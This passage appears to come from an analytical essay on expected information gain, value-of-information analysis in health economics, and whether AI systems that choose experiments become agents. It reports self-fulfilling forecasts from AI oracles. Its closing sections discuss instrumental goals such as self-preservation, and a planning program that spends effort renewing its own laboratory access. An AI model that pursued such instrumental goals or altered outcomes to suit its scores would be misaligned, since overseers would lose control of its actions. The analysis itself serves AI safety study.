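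Surprise also depends on whose expectations are used. If the language model's training data lacked a fact that every specialist knows, the system can be rewarded for rediscovering it. If the model already assigns a high probability to a result that would astonish specialists, the system earns little or nothing. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that surprising a language model is only a proxy for novelty to people, and they suggest including the scientific literature in the calculation. The 2026 revision also lets researchers set how much weight the evidence gets and supply experiments to start from. The system has no research question, but it does target a particular language model's wrong or uncertain beliefs about the variables that somebody chose to record.

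### A hypothesis space that contains everything

One way to avoid leaving hypotheses out might be to include every hypothesis that a computer program can express. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that does this. It gives each of these hypotheses a nonzero probability, and a hypothesis loses half its weight for each extra bit in the shortest program for it.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. If "the drug works" takes one bit less to express than "the drug fails", it gets twice the weight, and the prior is 2/3 to 1/3. As we saw, that is enough to put Test A ahead of Test B. With enough data the choice of language hardly matters, but the experimenter has to choose the first test before seeing any data. No computer can calculate these weights exactly either, so a real system would have to use a shorter list, and someone would have to decide how to shorten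 it.

A universal list wouldn't settle the target either. It would include both whether the drug works and how the body clears it, and Test C would still rank first or last depending on which we wanted to know. If we made everything the target, we would also be counting information about the assay's random errors. Test A would then yield 1 bit, because its two outcomes were equally likely beforehand, and Test B would yield 0.88 bits. A coin toss would also yield 1 bit, so it would rank level with Test A and above Test B. Someone therefore has to say which unknowns are worth learning about and which are noise.

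### Whether choosing a target is a value judgement

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, because they have to decide how much evidence is enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do.

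To calculate EIG, even Jeffrey's scientist, who never accepts anything, has to settle on a list of possibilities and a target, and Rudner's argument applies to those choices. Leaving out the possibility that an assay is faulty is a small risk in a study of belt buckles and a serious one in a study of a drug. Heather Douglas made a related argument in 2000, that scientists should consider the consequences of error when deciding how to classify their data. In her example, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers, from a study of the chemical dioxin, disagreed about which showed cancer. Anyone designing such a study has to decide what counts as a tumor.

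Isaac Levi replied to Rudner in 1960 that scientists can commit themselves to shared standards of inference without weighing the practical consequences of each mistake. In later work he treated the inquirer's question, expressed as a set of rival answers, as an input to inquiry, and he considered seeking true and informative answers a scientific aim in its own right. On this view, a pharmacologist could study how the body clears a drug because the answer would explain many other observations. Choosing the question for that reason involves a judgement about what is worth knowing, but it needn't involve anyone's health or money.

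A target can also be chosen purely by convention. A laboratory could take questions in the order they arrive, or draw lots. If it draws the question about clearance, nobody has judged that clearance matters more than whether the drug works. This counts against the claim that every choice of target expresses a value judgement about that target. Choosing a target, like choosing the log score, also doesn't require a preference over states of the world.

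The reply is weaker as a defense of the idea that information gain is free of goals. People seldom choose research questions by lot, and when they have a reason for their choice, it is nearly always that some answers are more worth having, whether for science or for patients. That puts a value judgement into the inputs, which is the second sense of "goal". Even an arbitrary choice directs the research as much as a deliberate one would, so it still matters who makes it. For example, a laboratory that can run only one test and draws the question about clearance will run Test C and learn nothing about whether the drug works.

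## Costs, constraints and decisions that people must supply

A laboratory that has settled on whether the drug works as its target still has to decide which test to pay for, or whether to test at all. Health economists usually answer this with the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS), which *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines as the EVSI minus the expected cost of collecting the data. If the payoffs are per patient, then

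ENBS(e) = N · EVSI(e) − C(e)

where N is the number of patients the decision will affect and C is the cost of the experiment.

Suppose the regulator's payoffs of 100 and −50 apply to each patient, so Test A has an EVSI of 13 per patient. If the trial for Test A costs 9,000, its net benefit is 4,000 for 1,000 patients but −2,500 for 500 patients, and it breaks even at about 692 patients. Suppose also that Test B costs 2,000 and that 100 patients a year will need the drug over the next ten years. Each row of the table below changes one thing about this situation.

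| Change | Net benefit of Test A | Net benefit of Test B | Test to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 3,000 | A |
| The regulator can also approve the drug for restricted use | −3,800 | 4,000 | B |
| Approving a dud loses 200 instead of 50 | 17,000 | 28,000 | B |
| Only half the patients count, because the rest live abroad | −2,500 | 500 | B |
| A better drug will replace this one after six years | −1,200 | 1,000 | B |
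| Test A costs 11,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | B |
| The law forbids Test A | not allowed | 3,000 | B |

The probabilities are the same in every row, but each change reverses the recommendation. In the second row, restricted use has a payoff of 80 per patient if the drug works and −10 if it doesn't. This gives the regulator a good option even without a test and a better fallback after a negative result. The EVSI falls to 5.2 for Test A and rises to 6 for Test B.

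N in the formula depends on who counts, which is a moral or legal judgement, and on how long the decision will last, which is largely a forecast. The result also depends on the discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay. At 8% a year, Test A would no longer be worth its cost.

### The price of a bit

Expected information gain (EIG) is measured in bits, so an experimenter who wants to subtract the cost of a test from it needs an exchange rate between cost and bits. Suppose Test A costs 1 unit, Test B costs 2, and each unit of cost counts as λ bits. Test A then scores 0.366 − λ and Test B scores 0.396 − 2λ, so Test B is better if λ is below about 0.03 and Test A is better if it is above.

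Information theory doesn't determine λ. *Value of Information*, a paper on combining evidence from several sources, considers the same problem for variance. To turn better precision into a monetary benefit, the decision maker has to specify how much they would pay for a given reduction in variance, and that amount may depend on the initial variance. An experimenter who sets a price for bits also has to judge what knowledge is worth, which EIG alone doesn't require.

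Dividing EIG by cost avoids setting a price, and it favors Test A by 0.366 to 0.198 bits per unit of cost. But by this measure, a trivial questionnaire that yields 0.01 bits and costs 0.01 units would beat both tests. Fixing a budget also avoids setting a price. Two units pay for one run of Test B or two independent runs of Test A, and the two runs of Test A yield more, at 0.571 bits. But whoever set the budget has already decided how much to spend on learning about the drug.

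### How health economists supply the inputs

In *The irrelevance of inference*, Claxton (1999) proposed a decision-making approach to evaluating medical treatments. *Economic evaluation of surgical insertion of ventilation tubes* credits Claxton with introducing value-of-information methods to health economics. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* sets out the argument against relying on significance tests. Patients have to get one treatment or another, so the decision maker should choose the one with the highest average net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Uncertainty matters for the separate decision of whether to collect more data.

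*Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) is guidance from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research. Under this guidance, analysts describe the decision problem, build a model of it and assign probability distributions to the model's parameters before they calculate what more research would be worth. If they leave a parameter out of the probabilistic analysis, its uncertainty doesn't affect the result.

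Vervaart, de Jonge and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone for the Prevention of Infections*, used these methods to assess whether another trial in older patients with acute stroke would be worthwhile. A trial of 1,493 patients had already compared standard care with three cheap drugs, alone and in every combination, eight options in all.

To get payoffs, they measured health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health, and converted QALYs to euros. The Dutch National Health Care Institute values a QALY at €20,000, €50,000 or €80,000, depending on how much of a patient's remaining healthy life is lost to the disease. These patients lose 62%, so the €50,000 value applies. Giving all three drugs had the highest expected net benefit at all three values, but at €50,000 it had only a 34% probability of actually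 being the best of the eight options.

Resolving all the uncertainty would be worth €8,959 per patient. The EVSI of a new trial ranged from €1,697 per patient with 160 participants to €7,549 with 4,000. Vervaart and colleagues estimated that 1,291 patients a month would be eligible for the treatments and that a trial would cost €4.6 million plus €500 per participant. The best trial has 1,202 participants and a net benefit of €227 million if the decision will matter for five years, or 2,461 participants and a net benefit of €1,304 million if it will matter for 20 years.

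Delay limits the size of the smaller trial more than money does, since the trial would cost only about €5.2 million. It would enroll 80 people a month, so each extra participant costs €500 but also delays the result for about 16 future patients, each of whom stands to gain a benefit worth thousands of euros from it. That makes the time horizon an important input, but analysts often choose it arbitrarily. *Value of Information Choices that Influence Estimates* (Koffijberg, Rothery and colleagues, 2018) reports that they commonly use 5 or 10 years without giving a reason. Its review of 79 papers identified 16 aspects of an analysis that can change the result, some of them easy to miss. For example, analysts who don't mention how quickly doctors will adopt the best treatment implicitly assume that all doctors will adopt it at once.

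The value placed on a QALY can also affect the design of a trial. In *Pharmacist-led management of chronic pain in primary care*, raising that value from £20,000 to £30,000 reduced the best size for one trial from 780 to 690 patients per arm. A higher value makes health gains worth more, but it can also make one treatment a clearer favorite, which leaves less to gain from further research.

Once people have supplied these inputs, a program can decide when to stop a trial. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (Dymock, Marsh and colleagues, 2026) simulates a trial of two ways to protect babies from a respiratory virus, immunizing the infant or vaccinating the mother. After each round, the program calculates the ENBS of another round and stops the trial if the ENBS isn't positive. Immunizing the infant costs 260 Australian dollars more than vaccinating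 the mother, and the simulation values preventing one medical visit at 5,200 dollars, so immunizing infants is worth the extra cost only if it prevents at least 5 more visits per 100 infants.

In one scenario, 10% of immunized infants needed a visit, compared with 18% of infants whose mothers were vaccinated. The program chose infant immunization, the better strategy at these values, in 93.5% of 10,000 simulated trials. But if a policymaker valued preventing a visit at $2,600, infant immunization would have to prevent 10 more visits per 100 infants than vaccinating mothers does. It prevents 8 more in this scenario, so vaccinating mothers would be the better strategy.

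### Prices and prohibitions

Some experiments harm the people who take part, and an analyst can put a price on the harm and add it to the cost of the experiment. Koffijberg and colleagues describe one such cost, which is that some participants in a randomized trial won't get the treatment that currently looks best. Suppose the trial for Test A would injure some participants, and an analyst prices the injuries at 1,000,000. The net benefit is then 13N − 1,009,000, which is positive if the decision affects more than about 77,600 patients. A large enough number of beneficiaries will outweigh any finite price.

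A hard constraint, unlike a cost, removes an experiment from the list before anyone ranks the options. If researchers may not enroll people without their consent, a trial that would do so is excluded however many patients it would help. Assigning an infinite penalty to injuries would be a poor substitute for a constraint, because it would rule out every trial with any chance of injuring someone. A constraint can be more specific, forbidding a particular way of treating participants or any risk above a stated level.

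The loss from a constraint is the difference in value between the best forbidden experiment and the best permitted one. In the first table, forbidding Test A reduces the value available to the regulator by 1,000. People can calculate this loss and still keep the constraint. But if they would lift it whenever the loss became large enough, they are weighing the rule against the lost value rather than treating it as a constraint.

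Research on people also shows how a constraint can be open to revision without being a price. Van der Wilt, Grutters and colleagues (2018), in *Combining value of information analysis and ethical argumentation in decisions on participation*, consider newer blood thinners for premenopausal women with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. The main trials had enrolled mostly older men. Evidence suggested that the newer drugs caused more bleeding in younger women, and doctors had no established way to stop it. A value-of-information analysis put the probability that the older drugs were better for these women at 22%, and the cost of the uncertainty at about €22 million, probably much more than a study would cost.

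Van der Wilt and colleagues treated the ethics of enrolling the women as a separate question, instead of subtracting a price for bleeding from the €22 million. They started from the norm that the benefits to participants should outweigh the harms, then argued for an exception for women who understand the risk and accept it partly to help others. They based this exception on respect for the women's choices, not on the size of the benefit to future patients. They used the monetary figure only afterwards, to show that the research wouldn't be a waste of money.

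Dymock and colleagues acknowledge that constraints like these can rule out the design with the highest expected value. For example, people with a stake in a trial may want it to assign equal numbers of participants to every treatment, even if studying only some of the treatments would be more valuable.

### Probabilities from the system, values from people

Health economics suggests a division of labor for AI in which the system would report probabilities and people would supply the possible decisions, payoffs and constraints. A Scientist AI used as a guardrail would work similarly, estimating the probability of harm while people decide how much risk to accept.

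The main attraction is that people who want different things can use the same probabilities. The two regulators do this, although one loses 50 by approving a dud and the other loses 200. People can also see the payoffs and challenge them.

Two recent methods for choosing which questions a language model asks users have criteria that leave out what is at stake for the user. *BED-LLM* (2025) chooses each question by its expected information gain (EIG) and does substantially better than earlier methods at gathering information over several turns. *CLAIM* (2026) chooses the clarifying question that most reduces the entropy of the possible answers to the user's query.

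In *Value of Information* (2026), which concerns communication between people and AI agents, the agent takes the stakes into account. It calculates how much the answer to each question would improve the expected utility of its final action, subtracts the cost of asking, and asks the best question only if the result is positive. This applies the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) to a conversation. The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also compares asking with acting, but a language model supplies the payoffs by estimating how good a response would be under each interpretation of the user's request. The user may never see these estimates.

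The probabilities can be rough too. In *Learning to Explore Through Information-Directed Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, Zheng had a language model estimate how many bits each possible action would yield. On programming problems in obscure languages, choosing actions by how much they were expected to reveal about the solution worked better than a standard method based on reasoning and self-reflection. The share of tests passed rose by another 7 percentage points when the estimates also included information about which strategies were effective. These results show that the estimates were useful for choosing actions, but not that they were accurate. People also defined success for the model by writing the tests that its programs had to pass.

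### Preferences that nobody has stated

Most people can't write down their payoffs, so a system might try to infer them from past choices. But the same choice can fit many payoffs, depending on what the person believed. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) makes this point about inferring language models' preferences, and it applies to people as well. Suppose a regulator approves a drug after a positive result from Test A, and gains 100 if the drug works. If the regulator believed the drug worked with probability 0.84, the loss from approving a drug that doesn't work must be below 525. If the regulator distrusted the test and put the probability at 0.6, that loss must be below 150.

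The system could instead ask users what they value. *GUIDE* (2026) keeps a set of candidate utility functions for a user and chooses the next question by its expected information gain about them. It draws the features it asks about from real data on the options, because features invented by a language model, as in an earlier system, may not predict what people want. But questions take up the user's time. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) starts by assuming that the burden of one question equals the benefit of getting one more preference right, and then tries other ratios. So even finding out what people value requires a decision about how to weigh accuracy against their time.

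A decision rarely requires a complete list of preferences. If Tests A and B cost the same, and the regulator gains 100 from a good drug, the choice depends on whether the regulator loses more or less than 150 from a dud. One question can settle that. A system that tries to learn the regulator's whole utility function may ask many questions that don't affect the choice, so it is better to choose questions by their value for the decision.

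The system may still fail to ask about something important. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) uses simulations to study how language models' own preferences about information shape the questions they pursue. The model judges what is worth knowing there, and the paper points out that people may value the information differently. Users should therefore be able to volunteer concerns that the system hasn't asked about.

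### Who writes the list of options

A system that proposes the options can steer a decision even if people supply all the payoffs. Suppose a laboratory values each unit of cost at 0.02 bits, so that Test B beats a single run of Test A. Two runs of Test A cost the same as Test B but yield 0.571 bits, compared with 0.396 for Test B. A system that left the double run off the list would lead the laboratory to a worse choice, even if every figure it reported was correct.

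People can check for missing experiments by comparing the value of the best one listed with the value of perfect information. For the regulator with payoffs of 100 and −50, perfect information is worth 25 per patient and Test A is worth 13, so a better experiment could add up to 12. Running Test A twice, for example, is worth 16.4. No similar calculation can reveal a missing decision. If nobody has thought of restricted approval, the value of perfect information is calculated without it too.

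The best protection against missing something important is to let other people or systems add to the list. Varying the list can be useful even when it is complete. Vervaart and colleagues, for example, also considered a trial of only the three most promising strategies. With a five-year horizon, it needed 779 participants instead of 1,202 and had a somewhat higher net benefit.

### The optimizer's curse

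Even with the right payoffs and a complete list, the option with the highest estimated value is likely to be worth less than its estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options that are all worth exactly zero. If each estimate is unbiased and has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, it would be about 2. The highest estimate tends to be an overestimate, so a system that proposes many experiments and recommends the one that ranks highest will tend to overstate that experiment's value.

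The problem is smaller when the options differ in value. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. The original paper reported an average overestimate of 0.22, before Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation.

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior for how much such options are usually worth. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post whose writer also co-wrote a similar paper, notes that both papers do this with a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Suppose the net benefits of proposed trials are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of €1 million. One trial has an estimated net benefit of €3 million, with a standard error of €2 million. Another has an estimate of €1.5 million, with a standard error of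 €1 million. After adjustment, the expected net benefit is €0.6 million for the first trial and €0.75 million for the second, so the second is better.

If the prior and the error sizes are right, the chosen option is no longer worse than estimated, on average. But someone has to supply both, and a system may underestimate its own errors. Where people can measure what earlier experiments turned out to be worth, they could check the system's estimates against those results.

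### Relying on a single number

A net benefit of 4,000 for Test A depends on the assumptions behind it, though a busy regulator might simply accept it. Koffijberg and colleagues warn that figures in the same currency look comparable even when they rest on very different assumptions, and that funding research on that basis can lead to bad decisions. A figure can also vary widely within a single analysis. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* describes an Irish study of a leukemia treatment in which perfect information was worth €314,455 in the main analysis but €1,149,810 in a sensitivity analysis of the treatment's price.

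The system could report rankings under several payoff tables instead of a single figure, along with the points at which its recommendation would change. If we vary one input at a time from the first row of the table, Test A is the better choice only when the decision affects more than 875 patients, the test costs less than 10,000, and the loss from approving a dud is between about 41 and 62. Below that range of losses, neither test is worth its cost, and above it Test B is better.

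A regulator who isn't sure whether a dud loses 50 or 70 would learn from this that the recommendation depends on the answer. The calculation also shows how much a mistake would matter. If the true loss is 70, running Test A instead of Test B forgoes only 600, so the regulator may not need to settle the question. If the true loss is 200, the mistake forgoes 11,000, and it would be worth taking some time to find out.

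## Whether selecting experiments makes a system an agent

A regulator who always follows a system's recommendation is letting the system choose the experiments. It is tempting to conclude that the system has become an agent, something that acts on the world to achieve goals. The argument has three premises:

1. The system chooses among experiments by expected utility.
2. Experiments change the world.
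3. Anything that chooses among changes to the world by expected utility acts on the world for an end.

If all three are true, the system prefers some states of the world to others, and perhaps also persistently pursues an end of its own. These are the third and fourth senses of "goal", which EIG has so far seemed not to involve.

### From scoring tests to running them

Whether the premises hold depends on how much the system does. Suppose a program receives a list containing Tests A and B and prints their scores, 0.366 and 0.396 bits. It hasn't chosen a test, and its only effect on the world is the printed output. Any ranking can be described as maximizing a utility function, so describing the program that way doesn't show that it is an agent.

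If the program also recommends Test B, it has chosen only what to print. Nothing happens to any drug until someone follows the advice, but advice can have effects. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) studies systems that can only answer questions. In one simulation, a company's profit was 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the published forecast. If the company would have earned 6 without a forecast, a forecast of 6 is wrong because the company then earns 7.8, while a forecast of 10.5 comes exactly true. Rewarding the system for accurate forecasts would therefore favor forecasts that raise the company's profit, even though nobody asked for a higher profit.

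Recommending experiments is hard. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records that laboratories had at 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent had to commit to a next step, which was scored against the laboratory's decision using about 20 yes-or-no criteria. The best two agents met about 41% of the criteria. Nobody ran the experiments the agents recommended, so some that lost points may have been as informative as the laboratory's choice.

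In a third arrangement, the program controls a robot and runs Test B itself. The first two premises are now clearly true, because the robot uses up a blood sample and some reagents, and occupies a machine that someone else might have needed. But the program didn't choose the test for the sake of these changes, since Test B would have the same EIG if it used no blood. The program maximizes a reduction in uncertainty, which counts as a change to the world only if the program's own records are part of the world. They probably are, since a laboratory's notebooks are too. The third premise then supports the modest conclusion that the program acts on the world to have more informative records.

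Finally, the program might run a series of tests, using each result to choose the next. The premises hold at every step, and the program's earlier choices affect what it can learn later. Whether any of this makes the program an agent depends on what an agent is, and there are several accounts of agency.

### Three pillars and a test of symmetry

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which proposed Scientist AI, describes agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and be driven by them. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they fear, such as escaping human control. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example,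 may be very intelligent and want many things, but has no affordances.

Their test for goal-directedness is whether a system prefers one outcome in its environment to another, "all else being equal". A chess program prefers winning to losing, so it passes. A classifier trained to give high probability to the correct labels doesn't pass, because its training favors no label over another. But they say a classifier does have a preference if its training artificially gives one class twice as much weight.

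If the log score counts double when the drug works, a forecaster who believes the probability is p does best to report 2p/(1 + p). Someone who believes 0.5 would report 0.67. This breaks the symmetry, but it's odd to call the result a preference about the drug. The forecaster's reports are biased toward "works" in the way that a badly set thermometer reads too high, and the score gives the forecaster no reason to improve the drug.

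An EIG maximizer does not pass such a test with respect to the drug itself, since swapping the labels "works" and "fails" throughout the calculation leaves every EIG the same. The condition "all else being equal" matters because the grade of a scientist scored by the log score can still depend on whether the drug works. After Test B, that grade averages −0.72 if the drug works and −0.49 if it fails, because a drug that fails always tests negative and one that works sometimes does too. The grades differ only because the scientist's beliefs are more accurate when the drug fails. With equally accurate beliefs, the grade is the same in both cases.

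However, the maximizer ranks a future in which someone has run Test B above one in which nobody has run any test, and those futures differ in more than the maximizer's beliefs. The classifier also uses a logarithmic score, but it adjusts itself to fit observations it has been given, while a system that runs experiments determines which observations there will be. Bengio and colleagues therefore can't simply extend their conclusion about the classifier to a program that controls a laboratory.

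They also argue that goal-directedness requires a persistent state in which the system keeps track of its goal. A program that scores two tests and shuts down has no such state, but one that runs a series of tests needs at least a record of past results, and its criterion must stay the same from one test to the next. That criterion is usually a line of code that someone else wrote, so when assigning responsibility it is fair to say that the programmer has the goal and the program carries it out. This description does little to address worries about what the program will do.

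### The intentional stance

On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, something is an agent if the intentional stance is a good way to understand it. Taking this stance means predicting the thing's behavior by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly given them.

The stance doesn't help with the program that prints two scores, because anyone can get the same prediction from the formula. It becomes more useful as the program does more. Someone watching a robot laboratory work through a hundred tests may not be able to repeat its calculations. But by assuming that the robot is trying to find out whether the drug works, they could still predict that it will stop testing once the answer is certain, or switch to another method if one machine breaks.

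Such interpretations are easy to find, though. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines agents as systems that we can consistently interpret as solving a certain kind of decision problem, in which the decision maker can't see the full state of the world. The paper points out that even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation on which it influences hidden states. Its "actions" exist only in the interpretation, since the machine can't affect its actual environment. An account of this kind doesn't tell us whether to worry about a program that chooses experiments, because that depends on what the program would do, not on how we might describe it.

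### What the system would do if its outputs had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test instead. It suggests that agents are systems that would change their behavior if their actions influenced the world in a different way. One of its examples is a mouse that can step left or right to get cheese, which is usually on the right. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of this, the mouse will step left. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it won't change if the pipe gets wider.

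To apply this criterion to experiments, suppose a laboratory runs whichever of two tests a program ranks lower, and the program has this information. A program that only scores tests would still give the same scores, because how the laboratory uses them doesn't affect whether they are correct, so the program isn't an agent by this criterion.

A program that recommends tests may or may not select its recommendations for their effects. The difference would show if Test B had the highest EIG but the laboratory always ran the test that wasn't recommended. A version that recommends the test with the highest EIG would still recommend Test B, and the laboratory would run Test A. A version that makes whichever recommendation will lead to the most information would recommend Test A, so that the laboratory would run Test B. In an ordinary laboratory, both versions would give the same advice, so nobody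 could tell them apart by checking their recommendations.

For a program that runs tests, the equivalent is crossed wires, so that the command for Test A starts Test B. If the program is given this information and recalculates the EIG of each command, it switches commands and counts as an agent. If it works from a fixed table, it keeps sending the old command. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that an existing thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater began to cool the room. But they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this.

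| What the program does | Three pillars | Intentional stance | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores a list | Not an agent | Adds nothing to the formula | Not an agent |
| Recommends a test | Few affordances, so at most a weak agent | Adds little | An agent only if it would change its advice to suit a contrary laboratory |
| Runs one test | More affordances, and a preference for having run the test | Somewhat useful | An agent if it recalculates what its commands do |
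| Runs an adaptive series | As above, with a persistent record | Very useful | An agent if it recalculates what its commands do |

The causal test is the most useful of the three here because it shows where the argument from choice to agency fails. Both versions of the recommender choose by expected information, so both satisfy the first premise. They differ in whether they maximize a property of the test they recommend or of what happens after they recommend it.

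### Calling a classification a move

There is an objection to the comparison between a chess program and a classifier. Suppose someone trains a classifier to rate chess moves as good or bad. If a person then plays whichever move it rates highest, the classifier and the person together play chess as a chess program would. The classifier itself has not changed, and we have only started calling its outputs moves instead of classifications. Either the classifier was already an agent, or the difference between agents and non-agents depends on something outside the system. The objection applies equally to experiments, because a program that scores tests becomes one that runs them when its output goes to a robot instead of a printer.

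One reply is to accept that the difference can lie outside the classifier, which isn't an agent by itself but forms one together with the person who plays its moves. Bengio and colleagues (2025) say that even a plain language model, which only imitates human text, becomes goal-directed with the right scaffolding, the surrounding code that feeds it goals and acts on its outputs. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) go further and put all the agency a system needs into scaffolding that people can inspect. They want the predictor to predict what agents will do, but not to make predictions in order to influence what happens. They also state that their guarantees for the predictor do not prevent someone from using it as part of an agentic system.

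This reply is consistent, but it means that a safety argument about one component doesn't apply to the whole system. If a laboratory runs every test that a harmless scoring program ranks first, someone has to examine the program and the laboratory together.

A second reply is that the two systems differ in how their outputs were produced. Suppose the rules of chess changed so that delivering checkmate lost the game. The classifier, retrained on its old labeled examples, would give the same ratings as before, while a chess program retrained by playing under the new rules would learn to avoid checkmate. The finished systems may be identical, but the chess program came from a process that selects moves for their results. The difference is smaller if the old labels came from a strong chess program, because the classifier would then be copying moves that another process had selected for winning.

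EIG scores calculated from a formula are neutral in the sense that nobody has adjusted them according to what happened when a laboratory acted on them. Training on those results would change that. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider asking a system which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. To check the answer, they suggest funding the recommended project and another chosen at random, then rewarding the system according to how much better its choice did. This is a sensible way to judge advice, but it rewards the system for what its recommendation leads to. Bengio and colleagues rule out such training for their predictor.

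The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who looks for agency only in a system's outputs. It doesn't show that rating moves is the same as playing to win, because we can tell them apart by asking how the system was made and what is connected to it.

### Tests that pay off later

So far, each choice has concerned a single experiment. A program that plans a series of experiments looks much more like an agent, because it will sometimes run a test that is useless on its own.

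Suppose someone records whether the drug works as a 1 or a 0, each equally likely, then scrambles the answer with a random key that is also 1 or 0. They flip the answer if the key is 1 and leave it alone if the key is 0. The key test reveals only the key, which is unrelated to the drug, so it yields 0 bits about whether the drug works. The message test reveals only the scrambled answer, which is equally likely to be 1 or 0 whether or not the drug works, so it also yields 0 bits. Together, the two tests reveal the original answer and yield 1 bit.

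A program that always picks the test with the highest immediate EIG has no reason to start by reading either the key or the message. Suppose it can also run a weak test that is right only 56% of the time, which yields 0.01 bits. If it is allowed two tests, it will run the weak test twice and gain about 0.02 bits. A program that plans ahead will read the key and then the message, and gain a full bit.

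In real research, too, some experiments are useful because they help researchers interpret later ones. Measuring how much an instrument's readings vary from run to run gives no information about which of two drugs is better, but without that measurement a researcher can't tell whether a later difference between the drugs is real.

Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, worked out how to choose a whole series at once. Instead of choosing an experiment, they choose a policy, a rule that takes all past experiments and results and returns the next experiment. They prove that the total EIG of a policy is the sum of the EIGs of its steps, each calculated from what is known by then:

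EIG(policy) = average of [EIG(step 1) + EIG(step 2 | results so far) + …]

For the key followed by the message, the sum is 0 + 1. The usual method of maximizing each term in turn is shortsighted, because the choice at one step affects how large the later terms can be. Foster and colleagues give the example of dividing a line into three parts as evenly as possible with two cuts. The best cuts are at one third and two thirds, but someone who thinks only about the next cut starts in the middle and ends up with a half and two quarters.

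Calculating the best policy exactly is usually impossible, so researchers train a neural network on simulated experiments. During a real study, the network returns each new design in milliseconds, which is fast enough for an adaptive survey in which each question depends on the participant's earlier answers. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) also maximizes the information from the whole series of experiments, so its policy accounts for the long-term effects of each choice.

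This makes experimental design a Markov decision process, in which each step has a state (everything learned so far), an action (the next experiment) and a reward (the information gained). Huan and colleagues treat sequential design this way in their survey, and it allows researchers to use reinforcement learning, the standard method for training game-playing programs and other AI agents. In 2022 Tom Blau and colleagues gave each experiment its own reward, an estimate of the information it added, and trained a second network, called a critic, to estimate the rewards still to come. The critic's estimate can make reading the key worthwhile.

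Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, apply the idea to language models. They reward a model for the EIG of its next K questions, discounting each later question by a factor γ. Reading the key is worth nothing if K is 1, but 0.9 bits if K is 2 and γ is 0.9. The models they trained on Twenty Questions gathered more information than earlier methods did, including in unseen categories, and also improved at questioning patients in a medical benchmark. The rewards came from a fixed list of possibilities and a separate language model that estimated the answers, so the trained model couldn't increase its reward by changing its own beliefs.

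Planning matters for agency because the arithmetic that favors the key also favors other useful things. Suppose a program has three weeks and can run Test B once a week. It will lose access to the laboratory after the first week unless it spends that week renewing its access. Running Test B immediately yields 0.40 bits, while renewing yields nothing that week but allows two later runs, which together yield 0.66 bits. If the program can choose to renew, that is the best plan, and no one has to give it a desire to keep the laboratory. Keeping access is a small example of what Bengio and colleagues call an instrumental goal, one that helps with almost any other goal. Their main examples are self-preservation and control over the environment.

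We could prevent such plans by rewarding only the next answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this crucial for their question-answering systems, because a series of answers might be dangerous in combination even if each is safe alone. But the same restriction means the system can't be relied on to read the key. We could also let the system plan but keep actions such as renewing access off its list, which works only if people can tell in advance which actions to exclude.

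By the causal test, the network of Foster and colleagues isn't an agent, although the training process that produced it is. The network is fixed once training is over, so if someone crossed the wires in the laboratory, it would go on sending the same commands in response to the same results. A program that recalculates EIG from an up-to-date model at every step is an agent, even if it looks only one step ahead. This may seem surprising, since the network plans and the program doesn't, but the distinction matters for safety. When a new obstacle appears, the program will find a way around it if the model describes one, while the network will do so only if its training happened to cover something similar.

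### Learning a fact and making the world predictable

For the program with the laboratory, access was only a means to an end. A more serious worry is that a system built to reduce uncertainty would change the world to make it easier to predict.

Suppose someone has tossed a coin and covered it with a cup. Looking under the cup removes 1 bit of uncertainty about how the coin landed. A robot could instead reach under the cup without looking and set the coin to heads. This also removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin's current state, but it yields 0 bits about how the coin landed and destroys the evidence.

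EIG, properly calculated, doesn't reward the robot for setting the coin. Huan and colleagues assume throughout that the choice of experiment doesn't change the prior for the unknown, so an experiment can affect what we see but not the fact we are asking about. Under this assumption, looking scores 1 bit and setting the coin scores 0. A system that instead maximized the drop in uncertainty about the coin's current state would score both at 1 bit, and would set the coin if that were easier.

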